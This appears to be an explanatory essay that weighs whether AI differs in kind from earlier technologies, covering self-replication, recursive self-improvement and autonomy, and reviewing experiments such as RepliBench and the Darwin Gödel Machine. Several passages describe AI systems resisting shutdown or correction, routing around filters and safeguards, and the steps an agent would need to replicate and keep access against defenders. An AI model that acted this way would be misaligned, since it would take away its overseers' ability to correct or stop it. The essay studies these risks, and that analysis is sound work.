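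People disagree about how completely this cancels the evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, the inhabitants of a surviving planet may treat their survival as about 19 times more likely if the danger was low than if it was high, since 905 is about 19 times 48. Either way, a clean record is weaker evidence about extinction than about plane crashes, which leave people alive to count them.

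Sometimes researchers can find evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that earlier safety arguments had relied partly on the fact that the Earth still exists. They used the time of the Earth's formation instead. If something in nature often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. By then the New York collider had been running for five years on the basis of a report that relied partly on the Earth's survival.

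### When the safety argument is wrong

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues give the full probability. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

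Putting the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make such mistakes too. The American weapons programme had been right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 its designers expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield at most 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a contribution from lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

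The formula makes very small probabilities hard to accept as stated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about colliders. No human argument is reliable enough for such a number to describe the whole risk. Independent arguments help, as with the black holes, because the danger remains only if all of them fail.

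Critics objected that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because no proof that doing so is harmless can be perfect. Ord and colleagues replied that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, an answer close to Hansson's test of alternative causes. The formula therefore adds little weight to a fear that nobody can explain, and much more to one with a mechanism behind it.

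The correction also weakens confident predictions of doom. If an argument makes catastrophe 99% likely but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe would be 10% likely if it were flawed, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has many untested steps, so a reader could find it persuasive and still be much less certain of catastrophe than they are.

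### From earlier inventions to AI

A fair sample of past alarms about inventions could help people judge fears of ordinary harms from AI. It could show how often warnings about lost jobs, ruined morals or corrupted children came true, how bad the damage was, and how long people took to adapt. The sample would be most informative if AI turns out to be what some researchers call a "normal technology", one that spreads slowly and stays under human control. The examples people usually cite aren't a fair sample, but they do show that some of these fears were right.

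The same count would provide almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. For that risk, history is more useful as a record of how people checked extreme fears, which they could do when someone had described a mechanism precisely enough to investigate. The nuclear physicists compared two rates, and the collider physicists looked for old stars. Researchers have no similar equation for whether an AI system will stay under control, and no long-existing superintelligences to observe.

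The biologists' method is closer to what AI researchers can do. It involves testing the dangerous ingredients on a small scale, behind barriers, and relaxing the precautions if nothing goes wrong. This worked for recombinant DNA partly because the tests used the same kind of bacteria as the feared accident would have involved, and the bacteria did not become more capable between experiments.

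## Self-replication, self-modification and autonomy as grounds for a difference

People who think AI differs in kind from earlier inventions expect that AI systems may come to replicate themselves, modify themselves and act autonomously. Self-replication means that a thing makes working copies of itself without a person carrying out the steps. Self-modification means that an AI system changes its own code, its training or its successors, and it counts as self-improvement when the system becomes more capable. Autonomy means choosing and carrying out steps toward a goal without a person deciding each one. The bacteria that biologists weakened in the 1970s could multiply, but they could not design a stronger strain or plan a way out of the laboratory.

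Other things have some of these features too. A feature that weakens the usual safeguards makes a stronger case for treating AI as different if people have had little practice coping with it elsewhere.

### Copies that make more copies

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the worry about grey goo to other technologies. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines share the "dangerous amplifying factor" of self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but one robot can become many. States had needed rare materials or a large plant to make nuclear weapons, but Joy thought these technologies would require neither, so a small group or even one person could start a disaster.

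Joy explained the mechanism to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. Somebody has to set off each bomb a factory makes, but a flu virus copies itself inside the people it infects, so the harm can grow far beyond whatever the first person did. Limiting the amount that anyone can release is a good safeguard against a poison, but it gives little protection against something that copies itself. Joy worried less about a villain than about an ordinary business venture going wrong in a way nobody had foreseen.

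To see how fast this can go, let R be the average number of working copies that each copy leaves in the next generation. If there are N₀ copies at the start, then after k generations there are

N = N₀ × Rᵏ.

Let R be the average number of new copies each copy makes that survive long enough to replicate. The number of copies grows if R is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if R stays below 1. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each makes three new ones before it stops working. If defenders destroy more than 200 of the 300 new copies before these can replicate, R is below 1.

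| Share of new copies destroyed | R | Copies after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | About 350 billion |
| 60% | 1.2 | About 3,800 |
| 70% | 0.9 | About 12 |

Joy told Walker that defence has to be perfect, because people must stop every dangerous virus. But to stop any single replicator, defenders only have to bring R below 1, which in this example means destroying just over two-thirds of the new copies. Vaccination can end an outbreak this way without protecting everybody. The margin is narrow, though. If defenders destroy 60% of the copies, the problem keeps growing, while destroying 70% nearly solves it.

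Growth by a constant factor lasts only while the copies can find what they need. A bacterium builds its offspring out of food, and Drexler's assemblers would have built theirs out of whatever was around them. An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until suitable hardware runs it, and the most capable models need costly specialised chips. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, an agent replicating in the wild would have to get hold of its own model file, install itself on other machines, obtain money or computing power for the new copies, and keep its access when people tried to take it away. Suppose that an agent could reach 10,000 machines, each able to run one copy. If it started as a single copy and kept doubling, it would fill those machines during the fourteenth doubling. After that, the copies could spread only as fast as they found or paid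 for more machines.

A shortage of hardware limits how many copies an AI system can make of itself, but it does not restore the ability to stop the system by switching off a machine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers would become ineffective against an AI system that could replicate reliably, since copies elsewhere would keep running. Suppose searchers have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. They would find all of ten copies about 90% of the time, all of a hundred about 37% of the time, and all of a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts. Any copy they missed would still have to find new hardware faster than people could cut off its access.

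Joy's list covers three technologies, and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines over a network, have replicated for decades. Joy had worked on networks for 25 years and thought runaway copying on them was at worst a nuisance, because it only disabled machines or took down a service. By that reasoning, a self-copying AI model is no worse than a worm unless it can also do damage outside the network. An engineered virus may well be more dangerous, since it needs only human bodies to replicate, and they can't be switched off as computers can. If the whole argument against AI is that it could copy itself, the argument therefore does badly on Hansson's test of alternative causes.

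### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy's article at length in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accepted that self-replication was a serious matter but thought Joy was looking at technology in isolation. In their view, society and technology shape each other, so anyone who extends a technical trend without asking how people will respond is likely to be wrong.

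Their main example is the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows exponentially while the food supply grows only linearly. By their account, his reasoning implied that by 2000 there would be 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. There were about six times as many people, and food production had kept pace, because farming improved and people in industrial cities chose to have smaller families. In the growth model's terms, Malthus had treated R as a constant when it depended on how people lived.

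Replication did get out of control when a tropical seaweed escaped from aquariums and spread along the coasts of France and California, because it found suitable water and no predators. Brown and Duguid point out that people threatened by a disease, unlike the seaweeds threatened by this one, can organise against it by washing their hands, passing health codes and tracing infections. People had eradicated the weed from the Californian coast by 2006, which supports their argument. People can also respond to computer viruses, since the connections that spread a virus also spread the repair, and a user can always unplug the machine. Brown and Duguid expected artificial replicators to be feeble at first and to depend on special environments that people control.

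They also describe how genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s but faced protests, boycotts and new rules within a few years. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats exponential growth as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about AI. One reason is that Brown and Duguid thought robots were harmless largely because machines could not learn in any significant way or hold a real conversation, and they expected this to remain true for a long time. AI systems now do both. The argument also depends on society responding in time. Joy told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture. Nobody could measure that figure, but he was right to ask about relative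 speed.

The seaweed could not plan a response when Californians tried to remove it. Brown and Duguid's brakes work best on replicators of that kind, and their argument would be much weaker for one that could notice a brake and look for a way around it.

### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good described a different way for machines to surpass their makers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity. Yet Good (1966) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

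flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints a passage that defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. According to the passage, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

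Self-improvement would make safeguards out of date. Engineers who have tested a safeguard on one version cannot assume it will work on a more capable successor, and if successors arrive quickly, they may not have time to test it again. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, used self-improvement to explain why AI should not be treated like earlier inventions. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he accepted that many people who warned about past technologies had been wrong, but said that a system able to "automate the process of automation" is different in kind.

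In a loose sense, technologies have always contributed to their own improvement. Machinists use lathes to make parts for better lathes, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. But people still do much of the designing, and Good's argument concerns a machine that could do that too. Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", because each further improvement may be harder than the last, even for a machine that can design a better one.

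Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out when progress would speed up. Let A be the efficiency of the methods for training AI, so that A doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. Suppose that staff and computing power stay fixed and that

pace of improvement in A = c × Aᴱ,

where c is a constant. The exponent E is the percentage by which the pace rises when A rises by 1%. Each doubling of A then takes 2¹⁻ᴱ times as long as the doubling before it. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

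| E | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | Fades |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Stays steady |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | Speeds up |

When progress fades, the methods keep improving, but more and more slowly. In the bottom row, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Nothing physical can improve without limit, so E would have to fall before then. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a spurt need not last, though even a brief one would matter.

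E is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of existing methods on the search for new ones, which is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because good ideas become harder to find. The second is a loop in which better methods produce more capable AI, which then finds better methods. The strength of the loop is the product of its two steps. Suppose, hypothetically, that the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable. If a 1% rise in capability speeds up the search by 0.5%, then E = 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and progress fades. If it speeds up the search by 0.9%, then E = 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, and progress accelerates.

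People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept this way of putting the question. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated from existing data that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual increase had been about 9% since coding agents appeared and was rising.

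Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold with a reproduction number much like the R of an epidemic:

R = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which further progress gets harder.

Suppose an advance would make research 30% more productive, half of that gain gets through testing and training into the next system, and the same advance makes further progress 10% harder. Then R is 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 1.5, and small gains grow from one round of development to the next. If progress becomes 20% harder instead, R drops to 0.75 and the gains shrink each round. Growth also depends on how long a round takes. If an advance takes six months to affect the next system and R is 1.5, a gain can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however many researchers a company hires.

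Burtsev also shows why fast progress is poor evidence that AI is improving itself. A company can speed up by buying more computers while R stays below 1, and a process with R just above 1 may look slow at first. Watching each company separately can also miss self-amplification. If each advance leads on average to 0.6 further advances at the same company and 0.5 at a rival, neither company is self-amplifying alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

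### Hardware and experiments as bottlenecks

The usual objection to an intelligence explosion is that research needs more than intelligence. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 80 thinking and programming and 20 waiting for experiments to run. An AI system that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast cuts the total to 28 days, and one that does it a thousand times as fast still needs just over 20. The system can't make the project more than five times as fast unless it also reduces the need for experiments.

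AI might make up for limited computing power with better research, since a better researcher can often learn more from a smaller experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether AI companies can replace computing power with research effort, and its two models gave opposite answers. In one, research effort can largely replace computing power, but in the other, more of either is nearly useless without more of the other, so an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would stall.

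*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds another constraint. Sustained acceleration requires AI both to learn a larger share of research tasks and to do more work with each unit of computing power. If only the share grows, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the model's random trials.

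A system might also have no reason to improve itself. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) considers that the drawbacks of self-improvement might outweigh its benefits, or that designers might leave out any motive for it. It reports the usual answer that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. That answer matters less for the kind of self-improvement already under way, because AI companies want better models and direct their systems to help build them.

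These companies still decide when to train a model and when to release it, so someone can stop and test at those points. Self-improvement would threaten safeguards most if it removed those points or left too little time for testing. It could do some harm even without an intelligence explosion, since a company under pressure from rivals may skip tests when progress is steady.

### Goals that people can no longer interrupt

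In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that machines can do nothing original and that people can therefore always intervene. By then, a checkers program could learn to beat its programmer in 10 to 20 hours.

Wiener worried about the speed of machines, because people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he does not feel the position of his limbs. The owner of a bottle factory might program it for the greatest possible output and go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people cannot interrupt a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they must be sure that its purpose "is the purpose which we really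 desire".

Wiener's factory does not resist its owner, but a more capable machine might, as Omohundro argued using the example of a chess-playing robot. Stuart Russell's example, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to resist being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe how this resistance could combine with a badly chosen goal. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. They would discover a mistake in the goal when the machine began to do something they had not intended, and the machine would then have a reason to resist correction.

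Russell thought designers could keep a machine from resisting shutdown by making it uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts, the average result is 2, and if it shuts down, the result is 0. If it waits for the owner to decide, and the owner knows which case it is, the owner will stop the bad action and the average result is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off. It no longer has this reason to defer if it becomes certain of its goal or concludes that the owner chooses badly. Resistance to shutdown thus depends on how people design and train an agent, and does not follow from autonomy alone.

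Of the three features, autonomy bears most directly on Asimov's analogy. A knife does not respond to its hilt, so a cutler who has tested a hilt on one knife can trust the same design on others. An agent that detects a safeguard can take it into account when choosing its next step. If a filter blocks one route to its goal, the agent may try another. It can do this without malice if the safeguard obstructs its goal and it is skilled enough to find a way round.

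Autonomy changes how engineers have to assess small faults. A low failure rate in tests is good evidence that Asimov's pressure cooker is safe, because steam does not search for a weak valve. It is much weaker evidence about an agent, whose choices may lead it straight to the remaining fault. Similarly, a fence with one gap in a thousand panels stops nearly every ball that rolls into it at random, but not a person who walks along it looking for the gap.

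Autonomy is new in artifacts, but people have long dealt with this problem in one another. Burglars study alarms, embezzlers learn what the auditors check, and companies look for gaps in the law. Wiener also drew the comparison with human beings. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he imagined a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome who ended up directing his master. For autonomy, crime, espionage and government would therefore be a better reference class than knives and staircases. Safeguards in those fields include audits, patrols and rules that require two signatures, and their record is mixed. Banks keep most of their money, but armies sometimes overthrow their own governments. These safeguards also rely on the fact that people need sleep, fear prison and cannot copy themselves.

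Living things that cannot plan can also defeat safeguards. Joy mentions bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to the insecticide DDT. In both cases the poison killed the vulnerable ones, and the resistant ones survived and multiplied. An agent that can plan might respond to a safeguard after reading about it, without many generations dying first.

The simplest answer to these fears is that people could turn the system off. Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI system trying to kill them and turn the computers off. Others have pointed out that AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could manipulate people, earn money on financial markets and find resources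 without human help. They think the best opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds one. Their reply is persuasive about a superintelligence, which is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion, but it does not apply to every agent. A system about as capable as a clever employee would often fail to manipulate a suspicious manager, so the off switch would remain a useful safeguard.

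Vold and Harris also single out loss of control among three reasons for thinking that AI could be an existential threat. They judge that it is new with AI, whereas arms races and use as a weapon have parallels in nuclear technology. But the conclusion of their step-by-step argument about control is only that it is possible to build a system that threatens humanity. A sceptic can accept that and still ask how plausible each step is.

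### One try or many stages

Self-replication, self-modification and autonomy are more dangerous together than apart. People can switch off an agent that cannot copy itself, and they can stop a computer worm that cannot plan by repairing the fault it exploits. An agent that both plans and replicates might look for another fault while they repair the first. If it also improved itself, it might get past defences that had stopped its earlier version. Copies of one model would also share its flaws, so they might all fail in the same way at once. However, a danger that requires all three features can be no more likely than the least likely of them.

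Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. Barnett and colleagues quote a passage in which the two argue that engineers can test their ideas and correct their mistakes only until AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. After that point, a superintelligence that tried to kill people would succeed, so every safeguard must already work.

Part of this argument applies to any technology that could cause extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the accident. The physicists at the first atomic test also had only one chance to be right about whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can't properly test AI beforehand, because a weak system is in a different position from a strong one, and no equation links the two as the physicists' equations linked small explosions to large ones.

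Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no sharp line between the time before AI could defeat humanity and the time after. They compare AI to using genetic engineering to breed more intelligent people over many generations. The enhanced people could eventually defeat everyone else, but society could notice problems and change course in the many generations before that. They also argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without any grand solution, because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

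A slow increase in capability gives people more chances to find faults, but only those visible in weaker systems. If developers catch 90% of the remaining visible faults at each of three stages, one in a thousand is left. A fault that appears only when a system is strong enough to win against humans will survive all three stages, and a hundred more would not help. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with dragons, which would burn their captors once they were adults, however slowly they had grown. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can learn anything from animals that don't exist. They are right that the story is not evidence, but their own examples concern faults that people could see. The dispute is over how many dangerous faults would give some sign in weaker systems, and neither the dragon story nor the history of GPT models can settle it.

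AI's effects could arrive gradually and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* criticises the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for arguing that because AI's effects will arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies. Gradual change would, however, leave more time for the kind of response that Brown and Duguid describe.

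Some people who accept that AI is different are otherwise enthusiastic about technology. In "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that technology has mostly brought enormous benefits and that delay does great harm. He made an exception of AI because he thought it was a new kind of mind that could overtake human intelligence. A superintelligence that turned against people might leave no survivors, even on Mars, he argued, whereas most other disasters would leave somebody to rebuild. He proposed to keep accelerating technology while favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves. His view is hard to attribute to a general dislike of machines, though it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

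### The charge that the appeal to difference cannot lose

*But AI is Different*, an unsigned essay of 2026, argues that people could use "AI is different" to answer any evidence against worst-case fears about AI. It gives three examples. People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they may be able to control AI, but somebody replies that a future AI system will be more alien than any slave. Humans and chimpanzees do not pursue a single goal with perfect consistency, so AI may not either, but the reply is that a future system will be better at finding something to optimise. No company is firing its programmers to buy more computers, which the essay takes as a sign that AI is not improving itself, but the reply is that a future system will be able to get round the obstacles that hold back present ones.

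The essay identifies three ways of making such replies: putting superintelligence outside every reference class, assuming that enough intelligence can overcome any bottleneck, and inventing whatever difference the argument needs, which is easy because nobody has specified the system. The essay concludes that the premise "cannot lose", and that this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the chance of disaster at 1% or at 50%.

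It adds that arguments of this kind have led to poor predictions. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who debated the future of their economy intensely but overlooked what now seems most important, such as dispersed knowledge and the role of entrepreneurs. Even with archives, historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

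The essay goes too far in one of its examples. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. Some feedback therefore exists, though Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But the essay's general complaint is a fair criticism of anyone who answers each difficulty by saying that a superintelligence would find a way.

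A commenter under the essay replied that history can't settle questions about new mechanisms. The commenter thought the spread of earlier technologies is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all mental work. Electricity and television never did, but nobody had described how they could, and the mechanism is much clearer with AI. The commenter saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for judging the chance that people will lose control, and recommended humility about the results.

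Another reply came from Luci, which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with a stake in the matter. It argued that the essay's doubts apply equally to people who say that AI is relevantly like slaves or past inventions, because putting something unprecedented into a reference class is as uncertain as keeping it out. Luci is right about this. It then concluded that wide uncertainty calls for caution, but that conclusion needs more argument, since a precaution can also have disastrous effects.

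The commenter's reply is sound when the proposed mechanism is specific enough to be shown wrong. Physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air, which they could not have learned from the history of cannon and dynamite. Evidence could also count against the arguments from the three features. There would be less reason to fear replication if capable agents that tried to spread kept running out of hardware, so that R stayed below 1. There would be less reason to fear runaway self-improvement if E stayed below 1 while AI took over more and more of the research. The argument from autonomy would be much weaker if capable agents reliably left safeguards alone when they had both a reason and an opportunity to get round them.

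People who believe in these differences can still compare AI with other things. They can compare its replication with that of viruses and worms, its self-improvement with the history of research, and its autonomy with that of criminals, employees and governments. These comparisons are imperfect, and they suggest different safeguards.

### Six technologies and the three features

Nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine, so its row in the table describes the kind Drexler imagined. The row for AI agents describes what such systems can or might do, not how well they do it.

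| | Self-replication | Self-modification | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knife** | No | No | No |
| **Nuclear weapon** | No; the chain reaction makes more neutrons but no more bombs | No | No, though people can automate the decision to launch |
| **Engineered virus** | Yes, inside living cells | By mutation and selection, without design | No goals, but it spreads without direction |
| **Nanomachine** | Yes, if somebody could build one | Only if its design allowed changes | Could follow a fixed program without supervision |
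| **Computer worm** | Yes, on vulnerable machines | Some worms alter their code to avoid detection | Usually follows fixed instructions |
| **AI agent** | Possible if it obtains its model file and suitable hardware | Can help to develop its successors, while people still control training and release | Yes, within the limits of its abilities and access |

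## Controlled tests of the three features

Experiments can test how well AI agents copy themselves, improve themselves and work alone. Researchers give an agent a task inside a closed computer system, repeat the test with several models or with many copies of one, and count the successes. The results can be evidence for or against the claim that AI has these features. Barnett and colleagues wanted this kind of evidence when they asked for predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence.

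A test in which people tell an agent to copy itself measures only whether it can. Researchers have much less evidence about whether an agent would copy itself unasked.

### Replication in parts

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents built on two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to make working copies of themselves. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine, and the researchers announced that AI had passed a red line. Critics replied that copying was easy in this setting because the model's file was already within the agent's reach and nobody was trying to stop it. The experiment showed that an AI system could copy itself, but it was weak evidence about whether the copies could spread against real defences.

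RepliBench, which UK AISI published in 2025, splits self-replication into component tasks. Its 20 evaluations cover the steps an agent would need to complete, from obtaining its own model file to keeping its access to new machines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025.

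Agents that average 60% success per step can have very different chances of completing the whole sequence. Suppose an agent needs four steps and its success at each is independent of the others.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average | Chance of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even ability | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| Strong start, weak finish | 95% | 95% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 3.6% |

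These percentages are invented, but the second row is closer to what AISI found. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

However, an agent that can keep trying needs only one success. If each try has a 13% chance of success, ten independent tries would give it a 75% chance of at least one success. The number of tries it gets depends on whether anybody notices the failures, and AISI points out that a real agent would have to complete the whole sequence undetected.

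The tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, so passing them does not guarantee success outside the laboratory. However, AISI says it may generally underestimate what models can do. One reason to expect this is that results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up its work. On a standard programming test in late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

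AISI judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. Later models can work alone for much longer, and the steps that earlier models failed have probably become easier for them. The 2025 results are therefore better evidence that the ability to replicate was rising fast than of its current limit.

AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That is reassuring about accidents but less so about misuse, because a person could tell a model to replicate. Anyone can already copy the file of a downloadable model, so the first step is no obstacle for those models. AISI estimated that they were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The tests so far support part of Joy's worry, because some of the abilities needed for replication exist and have improved quickly. But RepliBench does not measure whether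 copies would multiply faster than people removed them.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Nobody could build a useful one, because it is practically impossible to prove that a change to a complicated program will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing. Their system changes its code, takes a programming test and records the result.

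The system started with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

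The first agent solved 20% of the problems on SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source software, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Luck cannot explain the 30-point gain on SWE-bench, because Zhang and colleagues tested their strongest agents there on 200 problems, which gives a 50% score a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

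The changes were the sort a good programmer might make. The agent learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, to attempt a problem several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. Most of these changes also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, solved 19% of the problems when Zhang and colleagues put it into the first agent and 59.5% when they put it into the best one.

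Two comparisons help show whether the system got better at improving itself. In one, the original agent made every change, however good its descendants became, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system always built on its latest version and had no archive, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The full system outperformed both. The first comparison is evidence for a small version of the feedback that Good described, in which better programs are also better at making programs.

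The feedback could grow only a little, though, because the language model stayed fixed and the system could not change how it chose agents from its archive. Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits the system. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best open agent designed by people that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but worse than the best closed ones. The experiment shows that the loop exists, but it gives no reason to think that E, the exponent from the economics of self-improvement, was above 1.

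Later systems have removed one of the limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some can edit the improvement procedure itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes others, including one that judges an agent by how productive its descendants are and one that alters its own tools during a job.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a closed system with time limits, kept every version for inspection and found no harmful behaviour. They still warned that a system selected only for its test scores could become less safe or harder to understand with each generation if the test did not measure those qualities. This problem is manageable in a run of 80 agents because people can use the archive to inspect them one by one.

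### AI that trains other AI

Rewriting a program around a model is a modest form of self-modification. AI companies would gain much more if agents could improve how the models are trained. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could improve safety training in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and revealing private information, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read earlier research, invented training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour on one processor per attempt. They shared results and continued for up to 48 hours.

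For each benchmark, the score was the part of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

If a model scored 60% before and 80% after, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean. If a method closes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0.27. The geometric mean would drop to zero if the method closed none of the gap on the third, so an agent couldn't earn a good score by fixing the fault on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

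The scores rose for all ten faults, and the training mostly left the models' general abilities intact. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect, ten successes out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. The gains held up when Chen and colleagues used the methods on models up to 4.7 times as large.

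The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But unlike the agents, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and luck moved their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues accept both objections and don't treat the result as a direct contest. The result is better evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers.

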